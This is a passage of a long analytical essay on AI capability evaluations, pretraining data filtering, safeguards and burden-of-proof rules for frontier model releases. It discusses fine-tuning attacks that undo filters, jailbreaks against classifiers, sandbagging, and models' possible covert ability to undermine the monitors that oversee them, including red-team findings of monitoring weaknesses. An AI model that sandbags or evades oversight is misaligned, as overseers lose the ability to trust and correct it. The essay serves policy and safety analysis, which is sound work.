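Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. If the document contains at least two, a small language model trained on labelled examples determines whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents never reach the second stage, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the main training set.

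They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could contribute to a threat. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

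O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. Attackers could undo earlier methods, which tried to suppress knowledge after training, within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly weakened one of the older methods, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

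This is a large improvement in relative terms, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to run the training. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much on computing.

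A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The test is easy, since the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the information could read it without a model. But a more capable model might combine many sources into a plan that a novice could not have put together. In OpenAI's study, web browsing was one of the two main reasons the model's biology scores improved.

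Lightly filtering the training data may achieve almost nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

Research in 2026 suggests that filtering is more effective at first than it had seemed, but that someone with a modest budget can still undo it. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences, without any viral proteins. Compared with unfiltered models, the filter held larger models back more than smaller ones. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. Recovery cost more for larger models, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that this trend continues up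 to the size of the leading language models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a paper from January 2026, had described putting dual-use material back as "still quite expensive for an adversary".

Developers can do more than leave material out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $80 protein model, which is only a guess, an attacker would pay about $1,600.

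### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

A model trained on general biology can't easily work out which mutation a particular laboratory observed in a particular virus if the documents that report it were left out of its training data. Hacking depends much more on abilities that a developer wants to keep, such as reading code, fixing errors, using tools and continuing after a setback. Removing the material that teaches these would ruin the model for ordinary programming.

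In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the largest recent example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3. According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in a general dataset and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

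Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker has chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
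| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest presumably came from better general coding and reasoning. An 81% success rate rules out any claim that the model cannot do such tasks, and Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with other models. The company doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own figures, the cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's score to below it, so without them it would have advanced the open frontier on this test.

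Other tests of hacking also suggest that general ability matters most. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too soon. Few of its problems were specific to security. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap between open and closed models more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. An assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, published by the US standards agency NIST, fits this explanation. On AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A developer could argue that such a model is not yet reliable enough to complete a long attack, but every company is trying to make its models more reliable, and no filter aimed at hacking would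 prevent that.

The protein study shows a similar difference within a single subject. Removing viral proteins from the training data worsened predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable. Maiwald and colleagues think this is because models can learn more about stability from other proteins. Predictions worsened mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed for the influenza family. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a category of data removes every ability connected with it.

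The language-model results don't cleanly compare knowledge with skill. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data of small models and asked them questions. Moonshot cut material only from the later stages of training a model roughly 400 times larger, and had it carry out attacks. Stricter filtering from the start might have lowered Kimi's score further. Moonshot AI now offers the weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so outsiders can measure how much fine-tuning it takes to recover the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed. Attackers can also fine-tune the model, which already scores 81%.

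## What have developers done as inability became harder to show?

When a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable, it can put safeguards around the model and argue that those are enough, provided it hosts the model itself rather than publishing the weights. Several leading developers did this for biological weapons between May and August 2025. They said that their models might have crossed a threshold, not that they had.

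### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

In January 2025 METR stated that its tests could not set robust bounds on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1. METR did not claim that either model was dangerous, but nobody could cite its results as proof that they were not.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, METR's Lawrence Chan explained that companies had implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releases. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon. But scores were rising fast. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score on a test like this doesn't show that a model is dangerous,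 but the developer then needs other evidence that it is safe.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, though it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that reached certain capability thresholds, and also for any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below them. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. In a longer report, it explained that Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

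In a TIME article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Anthropic treated the decision as provisional and reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the next level of protection, so it was still making an inability claim, but about a higher threshold.

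Other companies soon took similar positions. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. By August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Each company was concerned that its models could give substantial help to extremists, not to states.

### What the safeguards had to do

These decisions made the safety argument depend on safeguards. If a model may be able to help with a weapon, the developer has to stop attackers from getting that help through its service and from stealing the weights.

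Anthropic used classifiers to prevent misuse through the service. These are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. They were meant to stop long, end-to-end help with weapons, and in particular "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards consistently across many requests, but not to stop narrower jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls against theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. A model's weights are so large that a slow connection gives the company time to notice someone copying them.

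The security standard was aimed at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic had narrowed it about a week before the launch of Opus 4. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new wording excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

The other companies' arguments varied in quality. OpenAI published a reasonable outline of its safeguards and some evidence that they were hard to defeat. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. It claimed the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that level is not designed to stop organised criminals. Outsiders had found the old inability claims hard to check, and some of the safeguard claims that replaced them were no easier to check.

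Safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model that lacks an ability stays safe even when somebody forgets to switch on a filter, and developers lose that protection when they give up an inability argument.

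### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's next policy, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. Karnofsky helped design the first policies of this kind in 2023. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross while there was still time to prevent serious harm, and with enough evidence to persuade governments to act.

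Karnofsky's example is the Opus 4 decision. In February 2026, over nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite what he called a well-resourced randomised trial. He did not name the trial and said its results were forthcoming. It was probably the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, which had appeared six days earlier. In that study, about 5% of the novices with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks.

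The study is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision because participants could use Opus 4, as well as leading models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed.

But the result doesn't show that the risk is low. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An observer who began by thinking it 50% likely that AI doubled a novice's odds should still think it about 40% likely after the trial found no significant effect. The group without AI did slightly better, which justifies a somewhat lower figure, but not one low enough to rule the effect out.

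The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

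Benchmark results suggested a higher risk than the trial did. In a post on the lessons of the trial, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A developer could cite the trial to argue that the risk was low, or the benchmark to argue that it was high, and a sceptic could reasonably dispute either argument.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

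Anthropic's old policy required the stronger safeguards when there was this kind of doubt. The company could manage that at ASL-3, but the next thresholds would have required it to protect its weights from states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He felt enormous pressure within the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think it made unreasonable decisions. A finding of inability is weaker evidence when the people making it have strong reasons to avoid the opposite result.

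Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed much of that burden. The previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops the implied promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but security against states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

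Anthropic's stated reason, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay development if necessary when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports covered. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The format suits ambiguous results, because Anthropic can report them as ambiguous instead of having to place the model above or below a threshold. But unless Anthropic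 has a clear lead, no rating in a Risk Report requires it to stop.

The main criticism, made by Williams and Freund, is that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside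 review only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

### Moving the threshold

Version 3 also changed what Anthropic's models had to be unable to do. One old threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold did not yet require one.

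Two weeks later, version 3 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. In the July wording, a model crosses the new threshold in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled its pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation of research is a plausible cause.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computation together normally had the effect of a ninefold increase in computation each year, doubling the pace would require the effect of about an 81-fold increase in one year.

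Showing that a model cannot replace an entire research staff is much easier than showing that it cannot replace a junior member. Anthropic can defend the higher threshold, since it is worried about very fast progress, and a model might do a beginner's job without causing that. But the old threshold also required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, and Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to doing so. A reader who saw only that the model remained "below the threshold" in both February and July would miss how much the claim had changed.

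Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Under the July policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model could help such a team without crossing the threshold. In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross it, but also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An argument that the model is safe because it falls below the threshold does not cover this risk, so preventing it depends on the safeguards.

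### What developers still say their models cannot do

Anthropic's documents from mid-2026 still contain inability claims at several thresholds. The table shows its position on Mythos 5.

| Danger | Does Anthropic claim inability? | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | No, it treats the model as capable | Safeguards |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes, but with much less clarity than for earlier models | Red-teaming by experts and others, and automated tests |
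| Automated AI research | Yes | Comparison with its own engineers, the trend in capabilities, and outside testing by METR |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | In part: the model is unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly | Alignment tests, monitoring, and experience with earlier models |

The claim about novel weapons depends on the judgement of a few people. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below the threshold. That conclusion was based mostly on red-team exercises in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert counts as one independent trial and the model failed every trial, three trials rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence,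 and nine rule out only those above 28%. These figures understate the evidence, because an expert who works closely with a model learns more than whether it passed or failed.

Evidence about automated research is also getting weaker. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. The remaining evidence is mostly the comparison of its models with its engineers and the trend in capabilities.

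Outsiders still check these claims, though not always because the policy requires it. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review, as thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and its section on automated research in November, according to its list of publications.

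METR's June conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also an inability claim that rested partly on the trend. Similarly, Google DeepMind can place a model at one of its tracked levels and still claim that it falls short of a critical level.

### The inability claims inside a safeguard argument

A developer that switches to safeguards still has to show that some things are impossible. Chan described the change as a move from claiming the AI cannot do dangerous things to claiming it "cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". The second claim is narrower but has the same weakness, since a better red team might get past a classifier that stopped an earlier team. Anthropic expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to keep improving its defences.

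Safeguards also do not cover every attacker. If a company's security would not stop a state from stealing the model's weights, the company has to either argue that the model would give that state little dangerous help or accept the risk. The same applies to any insider whom the security standard excludes.

The most important inability claim of this kind concerns the model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the methods it uses to evaluate and control them. Much of the report's argument about misalignment depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misbehaviour and treats that as evidence that there is little or none. As with failed tests, this evidence is weaker if misbehaviour is less likely to be detected,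 and strong covert capabilities would make detection less likely.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on the model's ability to reason in ways overseers cannot read and its ability to keep secrets. The July policy also lets a developer's case about sabotage "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk is only just plausible. Later cases should combine monitoring, restrictions on what models can do and evidence about how they tend to behave. They may still include tests showing that a model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually have to go unnoticed.

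Tests of company monitoring give some reason to doubt claims that a model could not act unseen. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found more. The companies had not found these weaknesses themselves, but the fact that people found them doesn't prove that a model could find and use them.

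In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. According to Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported a rating of very low, but chose the more cautious one.

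### Did inability arguments fail within a year?

In the Transformer article of early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The prediction came true within months for the argument that models cannot help novices with known biological weapons. The companies that made precautionary decisions that summer stopped relying on that argument, and Anthropic has not returned to it.

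According to the article, the arguments would fail because models would be able to take dangerous actions. By the summer of 2025, the companies had established only that their tests could no longer rule out the models' ability to give dangerous help. The laboratory trial did not settle whether the models had that ability.

The forecast was wrong about inability arguments in general. A year later, Anthropic still held that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. In mid-2026 it was making inability claims about novel weapons and automated research, though with less confidence in both, and it had raised the research threshold in the meantime. There is little inability left to claim in hacking. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and its policy no longer mentions cyber operations among the capabilities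 it assesses for catastrophic risk.

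## Who should bear the burden of proof?

Many tests for dangerous capabilities now end without a clear answer, and someone has to decide whether the doubt counts for or against the model. People usually call this a question about the burden of proof, but the phrase covers three different questions:

- Who must produce the evidence?
- How strong must the evidence be?
- What happens if the evidence is inconclusive?

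A rule can demand a lot of developers in one respect and little in another. Suppose a law makes developers do all the testing but lets them release any model that shows no dangerous capability in an afternoon of tests. Developers produce the evidence, but the law barely restrains them. Another law might have government testers examine every model and block any that they could not show to be safe. The government would then do the work, but developers would lose out whenever the results were unclear.

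Few people in this debate object to developers producing most of the evidence. Buhl and colleagues argue that this is efficient because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and some of that knowledge is hard to pass on even if the law requires it. People mostly disagree about how strong the evidence must be and what to do when it falls short.

### The case against waiting for proof of danger

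In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In online discussions that year, critics objected that such a policy lets a company keep building more capable models until someone finds clear signs of danger. They feared that governments would copy the approach, and that auditors would then have to prove both that a model was dangerous and that its safeguards were inadequate. In other high-risk industries, the company has to show that its product is safe. The critics thought capability tests were useful, but they wanted regulators to demand more than the absence of an alarming result.

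In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turned this view into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would name the risks and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below every limit. The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. These figures are only illustrations, and Wasil and colleagues do not specify whether they apply per year, per model or over some other period.

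Wasil and colleagues take the principle from older industries. The designers of an American nuclear reactor, for example, must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion in the shuttle's equipment before the disaster. Feynman argued that the lack of an earlier catastrophe didn't guarantee safety, because nobody fully understood the erosion. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know why a model failed a test can't be sure that it will keep failing.

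A model's failure on capability tests would be only one part of the developer's case. Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about the model's internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One test they suggest would require a developer to pick out the deceptive models from a set that all behave identically, by examining their internal activity. Passing such a test would help against sandbagging, which behavioural tests cannot rule out. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, so no developer could have met a regulator's demand for such evidence at that time.

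### The incentive to test weakly

If a developer can release a model without extra safeguards whenever a test fails to reveal a dangerous capability, the developer gains from testing weakly. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the developer would have to add safeguards to 240 models if it used the test with an 80% chance of revealing the capability. With the 40% test, it would have to add them to only 120, and the test itself would probably be cheaper to run. The weaker test halves the developer's bill for safeguards but raises the number of dangerous models released without them from 60 to 180.

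A company can underestimate its model's dangerous abilities without anyone cheating. A company that gets a surprisingly low score on a programming benchmark will look for a fault in its test software, because the low score is bad for sales. A low score on a weapons test lets the company go ahead with a release, so it has less reason to look for a fault.

The pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic came from a closely related incentive, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences. Williams and Freund add that the old policy's exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards would have created another bad incentive. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

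It is harder to show how much these incentives have affected results. Some companies published scores far below what their models could reach, but haste or inexperience could explain this just as well as self-interest could. Several companies also applied costly safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models needed them. These incentives are still a good reason to have someone other than the developer judge whether the testing was thorough enough.

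### Does a safety case already put the burden on developers?

Defenders of responsible scaling policies replied to the critics in 2023 that a good policy does put the burden of proof on the company, because the company has to make a strong safety argument before each risky step. In their view, requiring a company to check whether its model is dangerous already does this, and the real dispute is about how good the checks are. One defender personally estimated that relying on Anthropic's argument at the time, that its model had tested below the dangerous level, kept the overall risk under 1%, but expected the argument to fail eventually as models improved.

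The defence is stronger for a full safety case than for a set of test results, since a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail transport, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a facility. A safety case also exposes its assumptions, so a reviewer who sees the claim that fine-tuning would have revealed the capability can ask what fine-tuning was done, and reject the case if the answer is poor.

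However, this works only if the reviewer has the power to reject the case. Buhl and colleagues also describe weaker arrangements, in which regulators either receive safety cases without being able to block a release or use them afterwards to judge whether a developer was negligent. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, that reviewing them involves subjective judgement, and that inadequate ones may sometimes pass. If a company writes the case, reviews it and makes the final decision, the starting assumption that the model is unsafe may have little effect. A safety case does make the developer produce the evidence, as its defenders say, but it does not by itself determine how much evidence is enough or who decides.

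Barnett and Thiergart give the strictest answer to both of those questions. They propose stopping development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions, which for high-risk systems would have to hold "with very high probability". But they think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, especially for harm that a model might cause by itself. Applied consistently, their rule would have stopped work on high-risk systems in 2024, whatever the test results. They would still want developers to run the tests for information, but not to use them to argue that a system is safe.

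### The problem of proving a negative

The opposite criticism is that nobody can ever prove that a model cannot do something, because there is always another method to try. If any doubt were enough to block a release, a harmless model could stay blocked forever.

In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce made a practical version of this complaint about Senate Bill 1047, a state bill on the most powerful AI models. An early version of the bill exempted a model from most requirements if its developer could show that it lacked dangerous capabilities, but the developer had to decide whether the model qualified before training it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a model can't be tested until it has been trained. A participant in the 2023 discussions who mostly sided with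 the critics had raised the same difficulty, worrying that developers might need to scale up their models to produce the evidence of safety that the rule would require before they could scale.

These objections are strong against a rule that requires certainty and blocks every model that falls short. They are much weaker if the rule accepts a stated level of confidence, or if failing to reach it leads to safeguards instead of a ban. A harmless model behind an unnecessary filter is still available to most of its users. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how large the filter's drawbacks are, which a simple calculation can compare.

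### A decision rule for unclear results

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let *L* be the loss that a set of safeguards would be expected to prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. A developer that wants to minimise the total expected cost should apply the safeguards when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Safeguards are worth having when the probability *p* that the model has the capability is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the safeguards and *L* is the loss they would prevent. If the loss is 100 and the cost is 1, the threshold is 1%. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher than that should want the safeguards, even if they think the model is probably harmless.

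We can then use Bayes' rule to work out how good a test must be to justify going without safeguards. The table assumes the same loss and cost, and a test that never reports a capability the model lacks.

| Probability of the capability before testing | Chance of detection needed for a failed test to bring it down to 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed |
| 5% | 81% |
| 30% | 98% |
| 60% | Over 99% |

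An ordinary test may be enough to show that a weak model lacks the capability. But if a model seems more likely than not to have it, the test has to be almost perfect, and few developers could show that theirs was. Even then, the developer can apply the safeguards instead of proving that the model lacks the capability.

This rule settles some cases where the evidence is inconclusive. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that AI doubles a novice's odds of success might still think it about 40% likely after the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If the threshold is 1%, that observer should support safeguards without waiting for a larger trial. The safeguards would be worth applying unless they cost more than 40% of the loss they would prevent if AI does have that effect.

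The same evidence may not justify a much more expensive measure. If pausing development cost 60 and prevented a loss of 100, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of that loss were above 60%, so a probability of 40% would not be enough. In the grey zone Karnofsky describes, it can therefore be consistent to install filters but refuse to pause. A single burden of proof for every safeguard would be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

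The rule also shows when the worry about harmless systems is justified. In the earlier example, 760 models fail the 80% test, and only 60 of them are dangerous. Safeguards at 1 per model would cost 760 in total and prevent a loss of 6,000, so they are worthwhile even though more than nine in ten of the protected models don't need them. At 20 per model, they would cost 15,200, which is more than the loss they prevent, and the critics of precaution would be right.

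A developer can also apply safeguards provisionally while it runs more tests. Suppose that the safeguards cost 5 and that the probability that the model has the capability is 8% after a failed test. The expected loss without safeguards is 8, so they are worth using. A second, independent test with an 80% chance of detecting the capability if it exists would most likely fail too, which would lower the probability to about 1.7% and make the safeguards unnecessary. Deciding after the second test would reduce the expected total from 5 to about 1.9, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 3.1, including the cost of any safeguards in the meantime. The second test is worth much less if it shares the first test's blind spots.

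### Where people disagree about the inputs

People who accept this rule can still disagree about what it implies. The probability they assign depends on what they believed before the test, how good they think the elicitation was, and whether they suspect sandbagging. The expected loss is even less certain because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed because of the model, and how much damage they would do. Raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the line from 1% to 0.01%. The loss that safeguards prevent may be small if an equally capable model is already public.

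Besides the expense of running a filter, safeguards may deprive biologists of help with legitimate research and make users wait longer for a useful product. For a model intended for release with public weights, the main safeguard left is not to publish them, which gives up most of the value of the release.

People also disagree about whether to weigh costs and benefits at all when the possible harm is catastrophic. The fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues propose do not depend on what safety costs, but the decision rule can show what such a limit implies. Under that rule, if withholding a model costs $1 billion, refusing to accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost at least $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. A loss that large is plausible for human extinction but not for most cyberattacks. Someone might still defend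 the limit by arguing that extinction is irreversible, or that people who gain nothing from the model should not have to bear the risk.

The probability of harm at which safeguards become worthwhile may be much higher for a developer than for society, because the developer pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the loss. If safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, they are worthwhile for society when the probability of that loss is above 1%. A developer that expected to bear only 5% of the loss would compare a cost of 1 with a loss of 5, so its threshold would be 20%. At a probability of 8%, it would save money by releasing the model without safeguards, even though society would be worse off. Regulation can close this gap by requiring the safeguards or by making the developer liable for more of the harm.

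### SB 1047: an inability argument in law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February 2024. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar ability. It defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. These harms were mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, criminal conduct by the model itself that does as much damage, and other threats of comparable severity.

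A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". This required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or "may come close to possessing" one, "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". Those modifications included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combining the model with other software.

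This was an inability argument written into a bill, with a safety margin and a broad set of elicitation methods. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. To counter the incentive to test weakly, the bill treated a determination as unreasonable if the developer ignored foreseeable weaknesses in its tests that made the result inaccurate. A weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it before the release, or if certain government bodies or the testing organisations they cited had done so. A developer could not have relied on a harness with a widely known flaw, but the definition did not expressly cover a weakness that only the developer's own staff had noticed.

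A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the weights, was able to shut the model down, and followed a written safety protocol. It could also release the model with reasonable safeguards against misuse. It had to withhold the model only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. This was close to the decision rule, because an inconclusive test led to safeguards rather than an automatic ban.

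The burden would have shifted again in court, because the state's Attorney General would have had to sue, and in an ordinary civil case the party that sues has to prove its claim. Penalties could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### How the exemption disappeared

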